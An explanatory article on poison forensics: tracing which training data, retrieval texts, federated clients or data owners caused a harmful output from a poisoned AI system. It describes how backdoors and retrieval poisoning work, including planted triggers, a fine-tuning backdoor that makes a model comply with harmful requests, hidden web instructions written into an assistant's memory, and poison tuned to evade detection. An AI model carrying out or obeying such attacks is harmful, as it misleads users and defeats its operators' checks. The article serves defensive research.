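# Poison forensics: tracing harmful training or retrieval data after an attack on an AI system

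## What poison forensics is and what an investigation starts from

Poison forensics, also called poison traceback, is the work of finding which data caused a harmful output that an AI system has already produced. In a poisoning attack, someone plants data where a system will learn from it or look things up, so that the system later errs in a way the attacker chose. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, posed the problem for neural networks that classify images and software, and offered what they believed to be its first solution. They took the idea from digital forensics, in which investigators reconstruct a computer break-in from the traces it left. An investigation starts from an incident, meaning one input and the wrong output it produced, and works backwards to the data.

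### A stop sign and a chief executive

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and gave the picture to an image classifier they had poisoned. The classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were about, and took the note off again.)

How they managed this depends on how such a classifier learns. It is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. The network predicts the label of an example, a loss function measures how bad the prediction was, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then continues with more examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label in the dataset. A network that gives that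 label a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The training program decides how to shift the parameters using the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the label is true.

Gu and his co-authors added false examples to a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network misclassified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

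The other incident can happen without tampering with training. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using texts from a knowledge database, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a company's documents. A component called the retriever turns the question and every text in the database into lists of numbers, measures how similar each text is to the question, and passes the K most similar texts to the model along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is and gets the answer "Tim Cook" because someone has planted texts that say so.

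A planted text must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, so Zou and colleagues built each text by joining two pieces, one to get the text retrieved and one to produce the answer. When they added five such texts per target question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on one benchmark. Their simulated attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the language model.

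Retrieval poisoning does not change the model's parameters. In many deployments the operator could not inspect them anyway, because a third party hosts the model and provides its outputs but no parameters or gradients. Investigations of training poisoning and retrieval poisoning therefore start with different access. Shan and colleagues assume an investigator who works for the model's owner, or for someone the owner trusts, and who has the parameters, the training pipeline, all the training data and the exact input and output of the incident. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to RAG in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They assume an investigator who can read the whole knowledge database but can only send queries to the retriever and the model. Users report incidents through a feedback button, which sends the investigator the question and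 the wrong answer.

Neither kind of incident proves poisoning. Classifiers make mistakes even without an attack. An attacker can also make a cleanly trained classifier fail by perturbing its input, which is called an evasion attack, and a language model may have learned something false without anyone poisoning its data. An investigator has to determine whether poisoning occurred before blaming any data, and both teams built a check for this into their tools.

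### What attackers alter in training data

Attacks on training data differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. The altered stop signs are a dirty-label attack, where the attacker changes both the example and its label, and a person reviewing the dataset could notice the mislabeled signs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the example and leaves the correct label in place. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes clean-label poison images that look unmodified to a human reviewer and that worked on networks trained from scratch.

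Some attacks need a trigger, a feature that the attacker adds to an input to set off the planted behaviour. Researchers call this behaviour a backdoor. The Post-it note is a trigger, and in a language model a trigger can be a phrase. Dirty-label attacks generally use triggers, and clean-label attacks sometimes do. Shan and colleagues tested a clean-label backdoor in a malware detector, where the trigger was a particular combination of 128 features of a program file.

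Attacks without a trigger target one input, which the attacker chooses in advance and never has to modify. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced such attacks. A network represents every image internally as a point in a space of features. In later versions of the attack, the attacker imperceptibly changes some training images until their points surround the target image's point. The network learns to give that whole region the label of the surrounding images, so it gives the target that label too.

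If the attack used a trigger, such as a yellow square in the incident photograph, an investigator can search the training set for it. Without a trigger, the incident is an ordinary picture with a wrong label, and the training images responsible may have nothing visible in common with it.

### How practical poisoning is now

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested an assumption made in earlier studies of poisoned pretraining and found that it did not hold. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from text taken largely from the public web. The earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of that text. For a large model even a tiny percentage is an enormous amount, so the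 danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models read about twenty tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, read either half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working attack. They saw no working attack with 100 documents. With 250, the rise passed 200 in models of every size by the end of training, although the largest had read over twenty times more clean text than the smallest.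 Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. There, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

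It is unclear how much this threatens commercial models. Producing gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. More importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training, and they state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training, and that specialised systems in hospitals or banks, with narrower data and fewer checks, may be easier targets. These points are reasonable, but a filter would have to find a few hundred documents among 260 billion tokens. Planting the documents looks relatively easy,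 as Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

Most 2026 reports of poisoning outside the laboratory concern text that a system reads while in use. In February, Microsoft's researchers described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that hides an instruction. When a user clicks it, the instruction is stored in the assistant's memory and biases later advice towards some company's products. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI recommendations being "poisoned" to serve malicious results* quotes the company as having found "numerous real-world attempts" of this kind, but Microsoft's example of the harm, a ruinous purchase, is hypothetical. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which covers groups that coordinate misinformation for AI systems to pick up, reports a case with a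 visible result. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once said that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was more likely retrieval poisoning than training-time poisoning, because a search summary normally draws on pages found at the time of the search.

### Why trace an attack when one could prevent it

Preventing poisoning would be better than tracing it afterwards, but NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers have no foolproof defence. Shan and colleagues likewise note that researchers soon break each other's published defences. They see forensics as a complement to prevention, for the attacks that get through.

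The two tasks also start from different evidence. A defender examines a dataset or model that may contain a weakness, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The defender can only look for something odd, which requires a guess about what poison looks like. For instance, a defence called Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small and tries to reconstruct them from the model. An investigator does not need that guess because they already have an input that sets off the weakness. However, as Rose notes in lecture slides on *Poison Forensics*, the damage has been done by then.

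Shan and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They ran existing defences after an attack, as forensic tools, and scored them on precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the tool flags). The defences did well against the yellow-square attack on a standard set of small images. One called Spectral Signature, which looks for statistical outliers, reached 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall. Against a face-recognition backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses it fell to 43.2% and 67.4%, and against the malware backdoor to 2.1% and 15.1%. Neural Cleanse scored zero on both measures. Their own method, which clusters the training data and removes the groups that the incident does not depend on, stayed above 97% on both. Shan and colleagues adapted the existing defences themselves, so the exact margins deserve some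 caution. But neither of these two defences uses the incident, and careless adaptation is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Forensics also covers attacks that even perfect data screening can't catch, because attackers add the poison after the screening. For example, a company might screen its training set thoroughly, and an attacker might then break into the server and add poison before training begins.

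### Does tracing deter attackers?

Shan and colleagues also make the bolder claim that forensics can deter attacks. An attacker can keep trying to get past a defence and needs to succeed only once. Forensics reverses this advantage, they argue, because a single successful trace is enough to hold the attacker to account, and fear of this should discourage some attackers from starting.

A trace yields a list of images or documents, which deters attackers only if it leads to a person. It may well do so when the poison came in through a contracted data vendor or an employee. But Zou and colleagues also list Wikipedia edits, fake news and malicious websites among the ways into a knowledge database, and investigators may find nothing behind those except an account name. Even a purchased dataset can pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers before it reaches the model.

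Shan and colleagues write near the end of their paper that assigning blame requires provenance, an accurate and tamper-resistant record of where each piece of data came from and who handled it. They call this an open problem. They also warn of false flags, where an attacker crafts an incident so that the trace points at an innocent supplier, and they want a human to confirm any finding before anyone acts on it. The hidden instructions Microsoft described raise the same problem. A planted recommendation names the company that profits from it, which is a useful lead, but a competitor could have planted it to get that company into trouble.

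Some people who poison data do not mind being identified. According to AdNews, a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their own pictures before posting them, to make them harder for AI systems to learn from, and TechRadar describes this kind of poisoning as an act of protest. The threat of identification does little to deter someone who poisons in public, and when thousands of people each contribute a post, there is no single culprit to catch. The deterrence argument for forensics seems sound for insiders and suppliers with contracts to lose, but weak for almost everyone else. Forensics can still help repair a system, because an operator who knows which texts did the harm can remove them, or drop the source they came from, without learning who wrote them.

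### Why the responsible data are hard to find

After an ordinary computer break-in, investigators draw a graph of causes, which might show that an email delivered a file, the file started a program, and the program copied a database. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because every training example adjusts the same parameters and so may have contributed to every output. One of the datasets in Shan and colleagues' experiments has 1,281,167 images. A causal graph for a network trained on it would have an arrow from every image to the incident, which is correct but doesn't help investigators find the harmful images. Security researchers call this problem dependency explosion, and they knew it from large computer systems long before it came up in machine learning.

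This is much less of a problem with retrieval poisoning. A planted text can affect an answer only if the retriever puts it among the K texts passed to the model, so investigators have few texts to check for any one answer, even when the database holds millions.

The other difficulty is that poisoned examples work as a group. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor but 100 did not. If a model were trained with 500, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. An investigator who found half, deleted them and retrained would probably still have a backdoored model, since 250 are enough. A tool that finds only most of the poison can therefore fail completely as a remedy. Investigators also can't test every possible group, because a training set of 50,000 images, which is small by current standards, has 2^50,000 subsets, a number with more than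 15,000 digits.

Poisoned examples in a group also differ in how much they contribute to an attack. Shan and colleagues found that the poisoned photographs their tool missed in the eyeglasses attack had hardly mattered. Removing them and rerunning the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08% on average, while removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02%. Timing seems to matter too. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, a document doesn't carry a fixed amount of blame, since its effect depends on what else the model was learning at that moment.

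The group effect has exceptions. Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poisoned image when the victim used transfer learning, which means adapting a network someone else has trained. They needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

In retrieval, the group of planted texts is smaller and works more like a vote. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG succeeds only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This makes well-documented facts harder to attack, but it also complicates the investigation. Suppose five planted texts name Tim Cook as a company's chief executive and one genuine text names the real one. An investigator who deletes the planted texts one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, will probably get "Tim Cook" every time and could wrongly clear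 all five.

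## Scoring training examples and contributors by their gradients

An investigator can test a suspect text in a retrieval database within seconds by deleting it and asking the question again. Testing a training example the same way requires retraining the model without it, so testing every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. Gradient methods estimate the results of these runs from an existing model. They score each training example by its influence on the incident, and the investigator examines the highest-scoring examples first.

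### Estimating what removal would do

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adopted influence functions, which statisticians had developed for much simpler models. The method calculates how the trained model would change if one training example counted very slightly more, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing that example.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all n examples. The average loss is then like a bowl with the model at the bottom, where the ground is level and the average gradient is zero. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε tilts the bowl by ε times that example's gradient, g(z), and the lowest point moves. In a steep bowl it hardly moves, and in a shallow one it moves a long way. The Hessian, H, is a table of this steepness. It holds the rate at which each component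 of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. At the new lowest point the gradient is zero again, so

H × (shift in θ) + ε g(z) ≈ 0, which gives: shift in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

Each example carries a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. What remains is the effect on the incident x. Its gradient, g(x), comes from the loss for the wrong label that the model gave. Multiplying it by the shift gives the estimate:

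rise in the incident's loss without z ≈ (1/n) g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The raised T means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A large positive value means the model would have been less sure of its wrong answer without this example. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training set. An example has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that barely affects the loss on the other training examples, because they then do little to counteract the change.

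For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so inverting it is impractical. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and g(x) step by step, without building the Hessian. They do this once per incident, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

One of their case studies resembles a forensic investigation. They trained a simple statistical model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen. The cause was not obvious from the model's parameters, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. They then calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misjudged child.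 The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

That model was a logistic regression, whose loss is shaped like a bowl. The loss of a deep network has many dips and ridges, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of any of them. Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a small neural network for handwritten digits that had not finished learning, after adding a correction term to the Hessian. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they measured the changes by continuing to train the existing network without the example, rather than retraining from scratch.

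Later results on larger networks are much less encouraging. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, ran into convergence problems and noisy scores when they tried influence functions on all 240,000 parameters of a digit classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, cite a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi titled *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Shan and colleagues tested influence functions against the yellow-square backdoor in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors.

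### Following the training run

TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by measuring how an example affected the model during training instead of how removing it afterwards would change the model.

When the training program takes a step on example z, it moves the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the step size. The loss on the incident then falls by about η times the product of g(x) and g(z). A positive product means the step made the model more inclined to give the wrong answer, and a negative product means it made the model less inclined to. The score of z is the sum of these estimated falls over every step that used z. If the scores use the exact changes in loss instead, and the program trains on one example at a time, the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the incident's loss over training. The gradient approximation is good for small steps. In a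 test on a digit classifier, it correlated with the true change in loss at 0.978.

Nobody knows the incident while training is still going on, so this version would require replaying the entire run. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals anyway:

score of z = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(x)ᵀ gᵢ(z), summed over the checkpoints i

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using checkpoints may reduce accuracy somewhat. Checkpoints also remove a source of noise. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the step-by-step version can give two identical examples different scores just because they came up at different moments in training, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score.

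If a training set has two copies of an image, deleting one probably changes nothing, so an accurate influence function would give both a score near zero. TracIn instead scores each copy by what it contributed to training. This is an advantage in tracing poison, because poisoned examples work as a group.

Pruthi and colleagues advise picking checkpoints from the part of training where the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very beginning and the gradients are too small to add much after training has converged. When they searched for mislabelled pictures, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

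TracIn was tested on CIFAR10 with 10% of the training images deliberately mislabelled. All images were ranked by their influence on themselves, and the first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, against less than 50% for influence functions. In TracIn, an example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient, added up over the checkpoints, so the test shows that mislabelled images have long gradients. Poisoned examples tend to have short gradients, so the result doesn't show that this ranking would find them.

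### Why poisoned examples rank low

Take a model with only two parameters and a single checkpoint, and ignore the step size. The incident's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A poisoned example has the gradient (0.3, 0.4) and a benign one has (2, −0.5). The raw products are

poisoned: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

benign: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.8

The benign example ranks first because its gradient is longer, with a length of about 2.06, compared with 0.5 for the poisoned example and 1 for the incident. But the poisoned example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the incident's. Dividing each product by the lengths of its two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 1.0 for the poisoned example and about 0.39 for the benign one, so the poisoned example now ranks first.

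Hammoudeh and Lowd explain why real poison has a short gradient, like the one in this example. By the chain rule, a gradient is the product of two factors: how much the loss depends on the network's output, and how much the output depends on the parameters. With the usual loss, the first factor shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the label. If the network gives an example's label a probability of 1%, the factor for that label's output has a size of 0.99, and at 95% it has a size of 0.05. Networks often learn poison early and with great confidence, because a clue like a yellow square is far simpler than the shape of a sign. Once the network has learned a poisoned example this well, the example's gradient is very small, an effect Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty.

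Researchers tested existing methods on a task that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified such digits almost at random, while those trained with them called every zero an aeroplane, so the added images were clearly responsible. None of the existing methods they tried, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions even ranked frogs highest. The zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs.

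Hammoudeh and Lowd fix this by dividing every gradient by its length, as in the worked example, so that only its direction counts. They call the result renormalised influence. Applying it to TracIn's checkpoint formula gives GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), which adds up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by step size. In the test with the zeros, the top five images were now consistently zeros. A variant divides each layer's gradient by its own length, because a few layers could otherwise dominate the score. In one of their networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but made up more than half of the gradient's length.

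Renormalising can help even though it discards information. Koh and Liang had found that leaving the training loss out of their formula made them overestimate the influence of many examples. Both results can be right because they concern different questions. Removing one poisoned example from a large group changes very little, so a low score is correct for that example, but an investigator wants to find the whole group. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested group removal on ordinary, unpoisoned data by removing batches of top-ranked examples and retraining. Removing the examples ranked highest by renormalised scores damaged the chosen prediction at least as much as removing those ranked highest by raw scores, and usually more.

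Shan and colleagues attribute the poor performance of influence functions to the group effect, while Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute it to the low-loss penalty. Training on many similar poisoned examples lowers the loss on each one, so the penalty is partly due to the group effect.

### Finding poison with renormalised scores

A ranking still needs a cut-off to determine which training examples to remove. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the examples' scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but the target of an attack also has a separate cluster of very high scores. They measure how far each score lies from the median, in units of the typical spread, and remove the examples beyond a threshold. Then they retrain the model and repeat the process if it still gives the wrong answer. The cluster also helps investigators decide whether an incident was poisoning, because an ordinary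 error should not produce one.

They tested this on four published attacks, choosing one target at random each time. These are the averages for GAS:

| Attack | Success rate before | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor (a burst of noise changes the recognised digit) | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning, no trigger | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
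| Clean-label image poisoning, no trigger | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Afterwards, the attack's success rate on the chosen target was zero in every case, as it had to be, because the procedure stops only when the target's wrong answer is gone. The small loss of clean data and the effect on inputs the procedure never examined are more impressive. Across all targets, the success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech attack and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

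The clean-label image attack shows that a model can be repaired without finding all the poison. Removing two thirds of it was enough to correct the model's classification of the target, while the other third stayed in the training set. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a working classifier, but someone trying to identify which suppliers delivered poison could miss one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also attacked their own method, altering the clean-label image attack so that it optimised the poison both to fool the classifier and to keep its GAS scores low. GAS's ranking score dropped from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. Across four pairs of classes, the clean-up removed between 17.5% and 85% of the poison before the model classified the target correctly. A low figure may only mean that the clean-up could stop early, but it still leaves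 much of the evidence undiscovered.

They expect the method to struggle if an attack needs so few examples that no lump forms, or if poison makes up so much of the data (say, 10%) that it no longer stands out. It would also fail if an attacker found effective poison that was no more influential than clean data. Their experiments suggest this is difficult for the attacks they adapted, but they can't rule it out for others.

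### Tracing clients in federated learning

So far the investigator has had all the training data. In federated learning, the data never leaves its owners. A central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and starts the next round. Because the server never receives the training examples, the investigator can only score the clients.

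Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, built a tool for this called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the model and every client's update in some of the rounds. After an incident, it calculates for each client

s = −Σ αₜ gₜ(x)ᵀ uₜ, summed over the saved rounds t

where αₜ is the step size, gₜ(x) is the gradient of the incident's loss and uₜ is the client's update. This is TracIn with an update in place of a training example's gradient. The minus sign is there because a gradient points uphill and an update downhill. A high s means that the client pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

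Honest clients can do this too. Suppose the incident is a stop sign that the model misclassified as a speed-limit sign, and one honest client's data consists of motorway photographs with many speed-limit signs. Its updates make the model more likely to classify any picture as a speed-limit sign, including the one in the incident. Jia and colleagues found that s alone was not enough to distinguish such clients from attackers.

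Their solution is a second score, s′, which the server calculates in the same way for a different input with the label "speed-limit sign". This input can be a genuine speed-limit sign or even random noise. The motorway client also gets a high s′, because its updates favour the label for any picture. An attacker's updates favour the label mainly for the attacker's own targets, so the attacker's s′ stays low.

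The server then rescales both scores to a comparable range and groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. It drops groups whose average s is not positive. For each remaining group, it divides the average s′ by the average s, and it flags the group as malicious if this ratio is no larger than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined. Suppose two groups of equal size remain, attackers with averages of s = 4 and s′ = 1, and motorway clients with averages of s = 4 and s′ = 6. Their ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and the combined ratio is 7/8, or 0.875, so the server flags the attackers and clears the motorway clients. It judges each ungrouped client individually against the same threshold.

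Setting the threshold from the data means the investigator doesn't have to guess one. But the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always lies at or below it. If any group has a positive average s, FLForensics will flag someone, even when the incident was an honest mistake. The investigator therefore needs to establish first that the incident was an attack. Jia and colleagues assume this has been done, though they also describe a way to adapt the tool to check. FLForensics can also miss attackers if they form two groups with different ratios and no honest group remains, because it won't flag the group with the higher ratio.

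Jia and colleagues prove that malicious clients score at least as high on s as honest clients with few examples of the target label, and that s′ minus s is never larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. The proofs assume that every client takes part in each saved round and that the loss changes linearly over each update. They also assume part of the conclusion by defining an attack so that a malicious update never leaves the incident's loss higher than an honest one would. The researchers concede that these assumptions may fail in practice, and rely on experiments for those cases. They simulated 100 clients, 20 malicious by default, on four image datasets and one of Twitter posts, and report accurate tracing under existing attacks and attacks designed to evade the tool.

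The records take up a lot of space. At four bytes per parameter, each update to a model with 25 million parameters takes about 100 megabytes, so 100 clients fill ten gigabytes in every saved round. Jia and colleagues consider the storage acceptable for a powerful server. They acknowledge that keeping each client's updates also raises privacy concerns. Privacy is a main reason for using federated learning.

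### Scoring data owners whose data stays private

Some organisations won't reveal even their updates. Several hospitals, for example, might want to train a joint model while keeping patient records from each other and from whoever runs the computers. With secure multi-party computation, each hospital splits its data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and sends them to different servers, which train the model together without any of them seeing the data. This also prevents anyone from inspecting the training set for poison.

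Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, adapted GAS to this setting. Their tool runs inside the secure computation and reveals scores only for whole data owners, because scores for single records could leak information about patients. It calculates a GAS score for every example, then averages only each owner's k highest scores, because averaging all of them would hide an attacker who poisons only a few examples. If 5 of an owner's 5,000 examples are poisoned, with cosines of 0.9 while the rest are near zero, averaging all the scores gives 0.0009, while averaging the top 32 gives about 0.14. Rose and colleagues found that values of k below 16 weakened the results on CIFAR10 and that 32 worked for several attacks, while a very large k lets the benign examples dominate the average again.

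By the time an incident occurs, the data owners may be gone or may have been legally required to delete their data, so UTrace stores the gradients of all the examples during training. To save space, it keeps only the gradients of the last layer or two and compresses each by multiplying it by a random matrix, which preserves the dot products between gradients on average. UTrace draws a new matrix at every checkpoint so that one unlucky draw can't distort the whole record.

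Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR10 among ten owners and made between one and four of them malicious, with the poison spread among them. They set the threshold for an accusation so that an innocent owner would exceed it only 0.1% of the time after an ordinary mistake. For comparison they used unlearning, which here means altering the model to approximate one that never saw a given owner's data and then checking the incident again. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method caught:

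| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (backdoor, dirty-label) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (dirty-label) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (chosen targets, clean-label) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor, clean-label) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

For BadNets, the unlearning method wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the innocent owners, while UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.02%. This difference matters when an accusation can end in court. UTrace was also more robust when Rose and colleagues added wrong labels to the backdoored examples to disrupt the unlearning method. UTrace still identified 99.5% of single attackers, while the unlearning method identified only 22%.

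Both tools miss too many attackers to be reliable against the two clean-label attacks. UTrace fails almost completely when the poison is spread over four owners, probably because each owner then holds fewer poisoned examples to fill the top 32 places. The rankings are more useful than the accusations. For Witches' Brew, the highest-scoring owner was malicious in every run, even with four attackers, when none of them crossed the threshold. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide which owner to examine first, but it is hardly proof.

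The test may also partly explain the low rate of false accusations. The ten owners had almost the same mix of labels, so none of them resembled the motorway client. Real hospitals differ a lot in the patients they see, and UTrace has no second score to protect an owner like that client. Jia and colleagues also report that GAS does less well on unbalanced data, even when all of it is held in one place.

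The secure computation is slow. On a fast local network, preparing the gradients for CIFAR10 took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that break the rules. This is still about half the time the unlearning method needed. Tracing one incident took under a minute without that protection and three to four minutes with it. Over a simulated long-distance connection, tracing with protection took about six hours.

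### Large language models

The same formulas apply to a language model. The incident's loss now comes from the harmful text instead of a wrong label, and an investigator can compare its gradient with that of any training document. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Calculating a gradient for every document at one checkpoint means passing all that text through the model forwards and backwards, which is roughly as much work as the training run itself. Using ten checkpoints takes about as much work as ten training runs. Storage is also a problem, because a single uncompressed gradient takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Random matrices can shrink the gradients, and Pruthi and colleagues reduced each of their ImageNet gradients to 1,472 numbers, but the investigator still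 has to calculate the gradients first.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes using only the last checkpoint as the usual way to save computation. This is a bad choice for tracing poison because, by the end of training, the model fits the poisoned examples with high confidence and their gradients are at their smallest. Pruthi and colleagues warn that using the final model alone can give noisy scores. In the experiment with the handwritten zeros, methods that used only the final parameters did worse than those that followed the training run, by up to a factor of ten.

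The text experiments with known poison used far smaller models. In the text attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd traced so well, the attacker put 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 clean ones for fine-tuning RoBERTa. This language model has 125 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Rose and colleagues also used film reviews. In an attack triggered by a writing style, their method, UTrace, caught 81% of malicious owners, while unlearning caught 5%. To save time, UTrace can shortlist examples by raw gradient products and calculate cosines only for those. Rose and colleagues had to give up this shortcut on text because the shortlist missed the relevant poisoned examples, as one would expect from the low-loss penalty.

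Checking such scores by retraining, as Koh and Liang did with their tiny network, would take far too much compute for a model with billions of parameters. Souly and colleagues' models allow a less demanding test, because the 250 poisoned documents are known and we can check where the scores rank them. A useful method would need a very low false-positive rate. At a thousand tokens per document, a training set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. If a method wrongly flagged 0.02% of the clean ones, the best rate in Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS results, it would flag about 52,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, and fewer than one in 200 flagged documents would be poisoned.

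## Isolating poisoned groups by clustering and unlearning

Poisoned examples work as a group, but gradient scores rank training examples one at a time. Shan and colleagues test groups instead. They treat the entire training set as suspect, split it into two clusters, make the model unlearn one of them and rerun the input that caused the incident. If the model is still at least as confident in its wrong answer, the error didn't depend on that cluster, so they clear it and split the rest. When they can't clear any more clusters, they conclude that the remaining examples are the poison.

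Each test has only two outcomes, so it is much easier than estimating how much one image among 50,000 contributed to an error. The test also suits poison that works only in bulk, because the model unlearns many examples at once.

### Turning examples into points

Splitting the data helps only if the poisoned examples end up together. Comparing pixels wouldn't achieve this, since a stop sign with a yellow square looks much like one without. Shan and colleagues instead compare examples by how the model would change if it forgot them. They represent each example x by a gradient:

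point for x = ∇θ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

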